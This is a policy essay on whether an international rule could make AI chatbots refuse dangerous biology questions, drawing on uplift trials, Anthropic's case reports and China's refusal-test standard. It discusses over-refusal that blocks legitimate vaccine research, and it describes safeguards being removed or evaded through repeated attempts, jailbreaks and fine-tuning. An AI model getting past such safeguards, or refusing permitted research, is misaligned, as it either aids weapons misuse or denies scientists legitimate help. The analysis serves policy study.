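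Under section 842(p), a human expert could lawfully answer all three people who ask the virus question. An expert whom the attacker deceived would neither intend nor know of a crime. This is fair to the expert, but the attacker still gets the answer. If a treaty applied the same rule to AI companies, it would cover a developer that knowingly sold a model to terrorists. It might also cover a company that ignored a customer's stated plan, although it is unclear when a company "knows" something that the customer has told only its software.

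Courts can work out intent from purchases, private messages and witnesses, often long after the event. A chatbot usually has to judge intent from only what the user tells it, just as it has only the email's text in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example.

Someone who asks a dangerous question can also be honestly mistaken about the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which aimed to make biological weapons, employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic's report notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of those researchers had asked a chatbot for help, even a perfect test of their intentions would have found nothing wrong.

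### Who is asking

The same report describes five biology cases in which Anthropic had to make such judgements itself. It says of the scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm". According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company said it could not determine whether the research was legitimate and had erred on the side of caution. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it had rarely settled whether the research itself was dangerous.

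In May 2026 an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic accepts that similar research could help develop better vaccines. The company became more suspicious because the applicants appeared to be civilians but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days.

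In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave mostly clerical help. The project could have helped scientists spot a natural pandemic strain early, or helped someone create an artificial one.

The filters let the other three projects through. In one, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project aimed to find out how a virus could be weakened, but the same knowledge could also help someone preserve or strengthen it. The other two projects, on venoms and toxins, had mainly medical aims. Anthropic says the filter worked as designed in both, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons.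 The company later banned the accounts for breaking its rules on which countries it serves.

In the two toxin cases, Anthropic acted on where the users were, which was much easier to establish than the purpose of their research. A location rule is easy to state but crude. It would block a vaccine researcher in an excluded country, however good their reasons, and would not affect an attacker in a permitted one.

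Anthropic concludes that a filter can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical biology. It thinks the most advanced biological abilities can safely be offered only to vetted users. This seems right for attackers who use false identities. But the people in these cases were working scientists, and at least one had a credible institution behind the research. Confirming their names and employers would not have shown what the research was for. Vetting would also have to reach the actual user, since the account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

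Anthropic chose the five cases because they were especially notable, so they are not typical. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

An international regulator would find an identity rule harder to write than a company does. Anthropic can exclude whole countries, and the American policy on pathogen research requires officials to keep a list of foreign "entities of concern". A body whose members include those countries would need a list that every member accepted, or would have to let each government vouch for its own scientists. A government with a secret weapons programme could then vouch for the people running it.

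### China's two banks of questions

A Chinese standard partly avoids the problem of definition by using examples. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). In that translation, the basic rule is that a service must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and must answer all others.

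An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Required in the must-refuse bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | No |
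| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | No |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content, for example in medicine | No |

Assessors build one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. They build another bank of at least 500 questions that it should not refuse. This second bank covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 on each. Assessors must update both banks at least once a month.

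To test a model, testers draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A separate test draws on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of those risks.

The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the sizes of the question banks and the pass marks for refusals appear only in an appendix marked "for Reference". CSET doubts that China can fully enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition among its AI companies. Some of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

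None of the 31 risks mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion, and much of it is political censorship. The list includes terrorism and national security, so an assessor could include questions about weapons, but the standard does not require it. The virus question is not obviously extreme and does not obviously invite illegal content, so a model would probably have to answer it no matter which of the three people asked.

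The method could still be useful for biology because it tests for both kinds of mistake. A regulator could fill one bank with requests for help with weapons and the other with questions from medical students and vaccine laboratories.

It would need much stricter pass marks, though. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions in a must-refuse bank were about biological weapons. A random sample of 300 would contain 12 of them on average. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would score 96% and pass. For weapons that could kill millions, a regulator would want a separate test with a pass mark far above 95%.

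Question banks also work best for easy cases. Assessors could agree on where to put a request for weapon-making instructions or a question about how vaccines work. But the right response to the virus question depends on who is asking, so they would have to choose one bank, leave the question out, or attach a description of the asker. If they left out every question of this kind, a model could get an excellent score without anyone having decided what it should do in the hard cases.

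### Whether a narrow core is enough

Supporters of answer restrictions can reply that a rule needs to cover only the clear cases. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot for practical instructions for making a known weapon that could kill thousands. A regulator could forbid that kind of help without restricting the virus question.

Drafters could not just copy their core definitions from existing law. In section 842(p), "weapon of mass destruction" includes a hand grenade. The American policy on pathogen research defines biological agents to include any microorganism that can spoil food, so bread mould would count. Such broad terms do little harm there because a second condition, such as criminal intent or a serious risk to society, limits what the rules cover. A filter that copied the definitions without the second condition would block a great deal of harmless biology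 and chemistry.

A better definition would probably name particular biological agents and ban only practical help with producing or spreading them. A regulator could check how clear the definition is by asking biologists in several countries to independently sort the same thousand questions into allowed and forbidden. If nearly all of them forbade the same 200, those questions would be a reasonable core for the ban.

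Anthropic's experience suggests that companies can build a filter around a narrow core like this. The safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known biological weapons, and it reports that its filters robustly block the subjects they target. However, the chikungunya and avian influenza projects were not requests for a known weapon, so the filters that stopped them already covered more than the narrowest core, including research that may also help vaccine developers.

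A strict core would also let through many dangerous questions. The student, the researcher and the attacker would all get a full answer to the virus question, so the attacker would learn whatever the model knew about escaping vaccines. The toxin projects, which involved new compounds, would be allowed too.

Anthropic apparently decided that restricting only a narrow core of questions was not enough. It could no longer rule out that its newest models could help a skilled user with dangerous research, so it restricted a wide range of dual-use questions on Claude Fable 5. This suggests that a clear definition can become inadequate as models improve, though it doesn't show that the wider restriction did more good than harm.

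The claim that dangerous questions can't be defined seems too strong, because people can probably agree on a small group of requests that a model should refuse whoever is asking. The objection is much stronger against a rule that tries to cover everything a skilled attacker might need, since a vaccine researcher needs most of the same information. Refusing that small group would help most if the likely attacker is a novice who wants instructions for a known weapon, and much less if it is a trained team working on something new.

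### Whether a definition would reveal what is dangerous

A public list of forbidden questions could create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, which becomes more serious as the list becomes more precise. An attacker learns little from the seven outcomes published in the American policy, since anyone can see that a virus is more dangerous if it spreads more easily. But a list of the specific changes to specific viruses that most worried experts might save an attacker months of reading.

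Precise rules are easier to follow, but the details that make them precise would often help an attacker. An engineer can't build a reliable filter from the phrase "significant negative societal consequences", and a scientist can't tell from it which questions a chatbot will answer.

Governments and companies already publish the categories and withhold some of the details. The American review body must report on its recommendations every year but leave out information that might compromise national security. Anthropic's report names some of the viruses in its cases but not the toxins or research techniques. China's standard gives the risks and the number of test questions but not the questions themselves, although a leaked question about discrimination would be far less dangerous than one about a pathogen.

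A regulator could do the same with an answer restriction, but it would have to give the details to every developer the rule covered. If 40 companies and testing bodies held the details and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about one in three. Leaving small developers out would reduce that risk, but those developers would then have to guess what to block.

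Refusals would also reveal information, because users can see roughly which subjects a chatbot avoids. Refusing a broad subject reveals very little, but if the model answers nearly everything about a virus and declines one specific detail, the user learns that the detail may matter. A somewhat wider restriction would hide the dangerous detail better but also block more of a vaccine researcher's questions.

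## Whether refusals would prevent a catastrophe

Even if a regulator agreed on a narrow set of requests that models must refuse, and every chatbot company complied, a refusal would prevent an attack only if the attacker needed the model's help, failed to get past the safeguard and could not find the same help elsewhere. Most research so far is about whether the model's help matters, and nearly all of it concerns biology.

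Researchers measure uplift by giving one group a model and the internet, giving another group only the internet, and setting both the same task. In a 2023 classroom exercise, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that no comparison group planned the same attack with a search engine, so the students might have found just as much without a chatbot.

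### Early trials of attack planning

RAND, an American research institute, added the missing comparison in 2024 by randomly assigning 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and AI to plan an attack either with a model and the internet or with the internet alone. Plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, note that RAND had only 15 teams and that the p-value was 0.64. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The models also dated from the summer of 2023.

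OpenAI ran a bigger trial the same year, with 50 PhD biologists and 50 undergraduates. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, access to GPT-4 gave them at most a mild improvement over the internet that was not statistically significant.

Peppin and colleagues (including Kapoor, the critic of nonproliferation) reviewed these studies and concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They stressed that gathering information is only an early stage of an attack, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They also found the research limited. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of the four studies of attack planning that they compared.

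That was a fair reading of the studies available in early 2025, but those studies are weak evidence that models are safe. Small studies like these can easily miss a real effect, and the models these tested are now several generations old.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested the later stages directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The group recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other half only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

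Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together simulate how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it. Staff who assessed the results did not know who had used an AI model.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models had got that far.

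Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase looks very unlikely.

The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

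A real attacker might have done better or worse than the participants. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to put the whole process together. But they had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for advice and had to promise not to study at home.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes the result less reassuring. It examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 completed the task, which seemed to show a lack of manual skill.

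However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual work was about 41%, not 21%. That is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may have been more able in other ways. But bad advice from the models clearly contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today might well find more uplift.

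### Why test scores may not carry over to the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3, but access to it and competing models made no clear difference to who finished.

A test question supplies the relevant facts and the right technical terms, and the test ends when the model answers. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, judge whether the reply makes sense and act on it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. Two-fifths of the participants who had models never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells depends partly on how the cells look. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than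 any one model.

Models also score lower when a test resembles real work more closely. *LABBench2* (2026) revised an earlier set of biology tests so that models had to write their own answers and, in some cases, find or read files first. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model.

Small chances of failure also add up over a long experiment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an experiment has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is about 11%. If a model raised the chance at each step to 85%, the overall chance would be about 20%. This may be one reason people can do slightly better at almost every step without many more of them finishing. Still, a modest improvement at each step can nearly double the number who succeed, and researchers would need roughly 500 participants to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

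Sceptics often attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term groups together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in a few weeks without a teacher, but that diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills.

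The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells. But hardly anyone in either group completed the full sequence. Jia and colleagues work for SecureBio, a non-profit that aims to reduce biological risks and builds many of the tests in this field. They are therefore not neutral, but neither are AI companies that assess their own products.

Robots could eventually do some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that wrote a procedure for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. If such robots became common and easy to hire, a person's lack of manual skill would protect the public less.

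### What the newer trials add

Models help novices much more with work they can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models beat novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that novices with models were on average 4.16 times as accurate as those without. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the underlying rates at 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. The groups were also small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests over two months, and 47 people with a scientific background did the programming tasks, typically one task each.

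Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial of attack planning. Their 527 participants had little or no scientific knowledge of the relevant field. Some wrote a plan with an unreleased frontier model, some wrote one with a search engine, and others wrote one without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

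The team set a demanding standard in advance. An improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Plans for radiological attacks met this standard, but chemical, biological and nuclear plans did not, and biological plans showed the least uplift. Experts thought that 19% of the biological plans written with the model contained expert-level instructions. But the lowest of the graders' average estimates of the chance that such a plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. Nobody carried out the plans, so these are experts' guesses about what would happen.

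The newest trial appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the American company Reflection AI published in November 2026 with its first open-weight model, Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to recreate a past pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam users averaged 0.4 and the Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

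Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't really show that, because it compares one model with another and had no group that worked with only the internet. The person who scored 56 also deserves more attention than the averages, because the risk of a biological attack depends on how many people succeed, and one may be enough. With only ten people in each group, we can learn almost nothing from the trial about how common such people are.

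Most of these trials tested novices. Trained biologists may be more dangerous users, since they have fewer gaps in their knowledge and can tell good advice from bad. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans for a catastrophe was fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, let experts test many more biological designs. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that agents can begin to operate specialised biological software, which could help people who don't know how to use it.

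Uplift in a laboratory is several steps away from a change in pandemic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt to connect the two. Forecasters thought that if a repeat of the Active Site trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. That is only a judgement, and the forecasters had overestimated how well people with models would do in the trial itself. They expected 27% of them to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure.

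The trials suggest that models up to 2025 gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. The advantage is much larger for work done on a computer, and the laboratory advantage is probably growing. This makes refusals worth considering, but it doesn't support the claim that a typical novice needs only a chatbot's answer to build a working weapon.

### How well safeguards hold

The most recent figures on refusals cover open-weight models. Reflection AI gave Beam and 12 other open models 398 high-risk biology requests, using *BioTIER* (2026), a test from SecureBio that also checks whether models answer harmless questions. Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the high-risk requests, Beam 65% and GPT-OSS-120B 61%. None of the other ten refused more than 36%.

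Reflection AI also reports that Beam declines or redirects 89% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm in the company's own tests. Both figures can be correct, since the requests differ, but they would give a regulator very different impressions. BioTIER is also fairly easy to pass, because it makes each request only once, and a model that refuses once may give in to someone who persists.

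Hosted chatbots have weaknesses too, even though their developers can add filters and account checks. In July 2026 the technology company Cisco found that none of the major chatbots it tested fully resisted attempts to obtain information about biological weapons, and the failure rate reached 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). Information about a weapon may be far from enough to build one, so this rate does not measure the share of attackers who would get a usable plan.

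The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2025 that people could remove a model's safeguards within minutes and that methods for making safeguards resistant to tampering were still inadequate, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

Some developers report better results. Anthropic says its filters robustly block the subjects they target. After the trial found uplift for radiological attacks, Amazon's researchers retrained their model and updated its filters, and the model no longer met the threshold in a second round of tests. These are the companies' own assessments, but they suggest that developers who control their service can fix a specific weakness once they know about it.

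A safeguard can also stop a smaller share of attackers than of requests, because attackers can try again. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and an attacker tries ten times. If each attempt were independent, the attacker would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a company may notice the pattern and close the account. An attacker would also probably need many different answers. But closing accounts has limits, as Anthropic found in the chikungunya case.

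Refusals work best against novices who ask for help making a known weapon, but these are also the people least likely to succeed with that help. Still, novices far outnumber experts, and stopping them will matter much more if models become good enough to guide them through the laboratory work.

### Where a refused user could go

A refusal rule binds whoever runs the model. For a hosted chatbot, that is a company the regulator can test and fine. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the rule binds that person. The regulator does not know who they are, and an attacker won't obey the rule.

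A treaty could still require developers to train refusals into open models before releasing them. This would stop people who don't know how to modify a model or don't bother, and Reflection AI's results show that developers could make these refusals much better. But a user can remove the refusals later. At the moment, many users wouldn't need to, since 10 of the 13 open models in the BioTIER test answered most of the high-risk requests without modification.

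Whether this defeats the purpose of a refusal rule depends on how good the open models are. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 beat the 31% reference score for expert biologists, and Beam scored highest at 61%. As with o3, that does not mean they could guide someone through an experiment, but an attacker would lose little knowledge by using one. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate that the best models are only a few months ahead of publicly available ones supports this.

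The largest open models need expensive hardware, although users can rent it, and versions small enough for a home computer are usually less capable. If a new hosted model could do something in biology that no open model could, refusals would work well until an open model caught up. Refusals might therefore give some months after each advance to prepare defences, such as screening DNA orders.

Companies that publish open models often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available, is low. Reflection AI applied this standard to Beam and rated its contribution to biological risk as "Limited" because it found that Beam's abilities in biology were within the range of existing open models. This argument is reasonable for any single release, since withholding Beam would change little if an attacker can already download Kimi K3.

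The argument that a new open model makes no material difference to an attacker becomes much weaker if every developer uses it. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it, and its developer considers that increase immaterial. After ten releases, the best open model would be 63% more useful than the best one at the start. An international rule could avoid this by setting one limit for all open models instead of comparing each with the last. It would have to bind developers in China, since many of the most capable open models come from Chinese companies and the Chinese government supports their release.

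### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Some people who want both open models and protection against misuse suggest filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. If the developer does this well, a user who removes the model's refusals gains little, because the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

Filtering the training data would be the only safeguard discussed here that remains in a downloaded model and doesn't depend on the model refusing. It would also suit a treaty better than refusals in one respect, because the developer would need to do it only once, before release, and an inspector could examine the filter and the data.

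But filtering out dangerous papers has several weaknesses. An attacker who has the missing papers could give them to the model to read, or train it on them. A capable model might also use the rest of biology to work out some of what was removed, much as the physicist in Bostrom's example could work out how to make a bomb from the idea of fission. The developer would have to decide which papers are dangerous, which raises the same difficulties as defining a dangerous question. Vaccine researchers would also lose whatever the filter removed, unless the developer trained a second model on the full data and ran it on its own servers for vetted users.

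Filtering is more promising for a narrow set of information, such as detailed procedures for making known weapons, because an attacker who already has those documents gains less from a model that can read them.

Developers do not yet consistently filter training data for this purpose. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, but says it will add filters for specific harms in future models. Beam was trained without such filters, so its high score on the pathogen test is not evidence against them.

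### Whether restrictions make the danger harder to see

Gomes argues that limiting access to open models may make the world less safe. If governments restrict them and offer nothing in their place, he expects users to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies, where nobody can monitor what they do. A company that hosts a model can notice a customer planning an attack and warn the authorities, but only if the customer is still using its service.

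He also points out that closed models can share the weakness that makes people fear open ones. Researchers weakened the refusals of a closed OpenAI model by training their own version of it, a service the company offered to customers. A rule that applied only to downloadable models would miss this, although a company can at least withdraw such a service.

Restrictions would fall hardest on countries that can't train their own models. Public cloud data centres exist in 39 countries, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. Gomes thinks open models give the other countries one of their few ways to adapt AI to local needs without depending on foreign companies. He proposes building monitoring into the chips instead, under an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. People could then share models widely while the hardware recorded or limited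 certain uses.

His evidence for displacement is real, but it mostly concerns other kinds of users. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used banned AI tools. An employee who uses a banned chatbot to write emails is hardly comparable to a terrorist, who has more reason than most to avoid a monitored service, whatever the rules are. His solution also has a gap, because older chips without monitoring would remain in use for years.

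The argument is strongest for broad answer restrictions. Hardly any legitimate users would leave hosted chatbots that refused only practical help with known weapons, but many scientists might move to open models if the chatbots refused much of virology, and an attacker among them would be harder to notice. Negotiators who wanted to keep the benefit of monitoring would therefore have another reason to keep a treaty's list of forbidden help short.

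### A calculation with invented figures

The invented figures below illustrate how uplift, safeguards and substitutes combine. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without a model's help and a 3% chance with it. Safeguards stop 90% of attackers who ask for help from getting it, but 40% of those refused find an unrestricted model that is just as good.

Of every 100 attackers, ten get help from the first model they ask. Of the 90 who are refused, 36 (40%) find help elsewhere and 54 do not. The chance of success is 3% with help and 1% without it, so the average is 46% × 3% + 54% × 1% = 1.92%.

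If nothing stopped attackers from getting help, an average of 3% would succeed. Safeguards prevent a little over a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, or about 11 for every 1,000 attackers. The table shows the results of changing one figure at a time.

| Change | Attackers who go without help | Average chance of success | Successes prevented per 1,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 1.92% | 10.8 |
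| Safeguards stop 99%, not 90% | 59.4% | 1.81% | 11.9 |
| Safeguards stop 60% | 36% | 2.28% | 7.2 |
| 10% of refused attackers find another model, not 40% | 81% | 1.38% | 16.2 |
| 80% of refused attackers find another model | 18% | 2.64% | 3.6 |
| Help raises success to 1.4%, not 3% | 54% | 1.18% | 2.2 |
| Help raises success to 10% | 54% | 5.14% | 48.6 |

Over the ranges in the table, uplift affects the result most. If help raised success by the factor of 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, refusals would prevent about two successes per 1,000 attackers. If help raised it tenfold, the same refusals would prevent nearly 49. A regulator that relied on studies of 2025 models could therefore badly underestimate how many successes refusals by 2027 models would prevent.

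Once safeguards are fairly good, improving them achieves little while unrestricted models are easy to find. Even perfect safeguards would lower attackers' average chance of success only from 1.92% to 1.8%, because 40% of attackers would switch to an unrestricted model. Making unrestricted models harder to find or less capable would do more. For example, if using one raised an attacker's chance of success to only 2%, the average would fall to 1.56%.

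The calculation treats all attackers as equally skilled. More skilled attackers are probably better at getting past a safeguard and at finding another model, so refusals would prevent fewer successes than the table indicates. The calculation also leaves out attackers whom a company reports to the police after they ask for help, and those reports would make safeguards more valuable.

Preventing a third of successful attacks might not prevent a catastrophe. With 50 independent attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 78% if models helped all of them and 62% with the safeguards. Even if no model helped anyone, it would be about 40%. At these invented success rates, which are high, refusals can make a disaster less likely but can't be the main protection. If real attackers are much rarer or much less likely to succeed, refusals would still cut the risk by about a third,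 but the risk would be much smaller to begin with.

An international rule should also get credit only for what it adds. Companies already refuse many dangerous requests, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily in its five biology cases. If companies would stop 80% of attackers without a treaty and a treaty raised that to 90%, the average chance of success would fall from 2.04% to 1.92%, or about one fewer success per 1,000 attackers. A treaty that left safeguards at 80% but cut the share of refused attackers who find another model from 40% to 30% would lower the average to 1.88%. On these figures, limiting the release of dangerous open models would achieve slightly more than making chatbots refuse more reliably.

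## Whether states would agree and compliance could be checked

An international regulator could bind AI developers only if their host governments accepted it, and most frontier developers are in the United States or China. In the autumn of 2026, both governments said they wanted AI to be safe, but neither offered to let an outside body regulate its companies.

The Security Council heard both positions on 23 September, after Amodei and Altman made their requests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", AsiaOne reports. He instead invited allies to share the benefits of American technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides, and recommended open-source models.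 Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the companies' warnings. He wants to use Britain's 2027 leadership of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a single set of global standards.

China's position would be about as hard to reconcile with an answer restriction as America's. If every country may choose its own AI, each government decides for itself what a chatbot may say about viruses. If countries also promote open models, users can remove any refusals a treaty required. The British plan is more promising, but G20 declarations are not binding. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States or China, as members, could block a standard it disliked.

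Donald Trump was blunter than Kratsios. In November, he told Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). When Trump met Xi Jinping that day, Xi said that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

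According to one report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), Trump and Xi went further at that meeting and agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua did not report this, and such an agreement would fit badly with what Trump had just told the other leaders. Unless one of the governments publishes a text, it seems safest to assume that they agreed on nothing binding.

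### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments' confirmed agreements are more modest. In September the two countries held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports.

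A warning channel needs little trust, because each side wants to hear quickly about a dangerous system that has escaped the other's control. But Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Suppose an American company's filter failed for a day and a hundred strangers received detailed help with a pathogen. A biologist might call that a serious incident, but a diplomat might disagree and would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

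The planned agenda for the US-China AI dialogue is closer to what a regulator would need. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, put a shared definition of "major risk" first in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The next task would be to settle which incidents each country must report, how fast, and what happens if it doesn't. If the two governments cannot agree on what counts as a major risk, they are unlikely to agree on which biology questions a chatbot must refuse.

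The White House had promised the dialogue's next meeting by November, but it is doubtful whether it took place on time. On 8 October a reporter asked a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry for a date and whether senior officials would attend, and she told the reporter to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn, 2026). On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that it took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

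Analysts do not expect much progress soon. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, closing what experts cited by Castillo and Kurtenbach call a significant loophole. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that some analysts still thought the September summit mattered because its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

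### A framework that is not a treaty

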